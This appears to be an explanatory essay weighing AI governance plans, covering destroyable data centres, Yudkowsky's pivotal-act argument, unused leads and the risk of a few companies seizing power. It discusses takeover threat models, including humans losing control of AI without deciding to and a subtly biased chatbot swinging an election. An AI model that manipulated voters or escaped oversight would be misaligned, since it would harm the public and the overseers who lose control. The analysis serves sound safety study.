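If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than before it. Chips would have kept accumulating during the slowdown, perhaps to ten or a hundred times as many, so a new race would be correspondingly faster. The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's data centres, or each could build in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The plan would restore the old balance only if both sides were willing to carry it out during a crisis.

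Some critics want more time than this. In the LessWrong discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter who had worked on the scenario preferred much tighter limits on the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Another wanted to use the delay to make people more intelligent so they could handle the problem better. Kokotajlo replied that raising everyone's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen consider copying human minds into computers instead. They think, with very low confidence, that this could be done in three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget, and they call it almost hopeless in Plan C.

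Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, worries that people and AI working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He prefers a complete shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, but he thinks Plan A might produce enough alarming evidence to lead to one. According to thezvi, Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Anyone who agrees with Lee has little reason to accept the plan's drawbacks.

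The paper puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

### Stopping every rival project

Yudkowsky's objection to most of these plans is that one safe AI doesn't make the world safe. Suppose that n other projects later build equally powerful AI, and that each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

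1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each project independently has a 10% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five projects and 88% with 20. On this view, a careful leader that uses its whole lead to work on its own model has mostly postponed the problem. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the leader needs a pivotal act, meaning one that stops others from building catastrophically unsafe AI.

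The leader might instead reduce p. If its AI could stop nine out of ten catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe with five projects would fall from 41% to about 5%. The risk would still grow with the number of projects, reaching 18% with 20. Kokotajlo thinks defenders with more money and better AI could hold off most criminals and small states, except when biological weapons are involved, because a single terrorist with a good enough pathogen might be impossible to stop.

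Greenblatt and Larsen list several ways in which the leader's AI might deal with rivals after the handover. If making AI safe takes few extra resources, the leader's AI could give everyone the method, and most would use it. If safe AI takes far more resources than the unsafe kind, rivals in a hurry would refuse. The leader would then have to stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them or sabotage them. How much force the leader needs therefore depends on how many extra resources safety requires, and Yudkowsky's conclusion follows most naturally if it requires a very large amount.

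A pivotal act would require a dangerously powerful AI, and it would also be hard to carry out. Attacking another country's data centres could start a war, and a company has no right to attack anyone's. A treaty that closed all the projects would achieve the same end without either problem. Yudkowsky has himself called for an international halt, but diplomats would have to negotiate it, and they can't work as fast as AI workers.

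### Leads that nobody uses

A developer with a long lead may still do nothing useful with it, much as the United States did little with its atomic monopoly. The developer may lack the authority to act. A company can pause its own work, but it can't order a competitor to stop, inspect a foreign data centre or make people install security updates. Only governments can do most of these things, and the time they take to decide uses up part of the lead.

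The developer may also be unwilling to use its lead for safety. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, a longer lead won't make them much more careful, because they aren't driven by fear of being overtaken. Karnofsky still gives humanity roughly even odds of a good outcome if it stays reckless, and thinks well-chosen safety work can take few resources. On that view, a willing company could do more for safety with a lead of a few months than an unwilling one would with a lead of years.

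Or the leader may not know what to do. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that companies will improve their AI past the point where they should have paused, and will hand over control without ever deliberately deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AI is doing. Preparation could help, since a company can choose in advance which test results will make it stop. Forethought suggests that leaders would also understand their situation much better if AI improved forecasting and coordination before superintelligence arrived. If AI research takes off before AI has changed much else, they would have to rely on today's institutions.

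### The danger of a very large lead

A long lead gives the developer time to be careful, but also a great deal of power. Kokotajlo worries that between one and three companies could take over most of the world's work while choosing their AI's values in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone noticing, and someone who controlled robot armies could hold power without winning elections. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which would do little to help a president become a dictator at home. Greenblatt and Larsen include the leading company taking over the world in their list of ways to stop competitors.

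Plan A is therefore meant to provide time without giving anyone a large lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main elements, along with slower research and more openness. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, and others would be free to catch up. The plan would also limit economic growth, because small differences in growth rates can compound into a large advantage. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

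The objection, as in Yudkowsky's argument, is that more developers with powerful AI means more chances for an accident or an attack. The AI Futures Project relies on inspections and a common limit on capability to keep those chances low. Without such an agreement, a company in Plan C has to keep its methods secret to have any time at all, so it can't be open enough for the public to see how it uses its power. Outside evaluators like those Amodei proposes could partly make up for this lack of openness.
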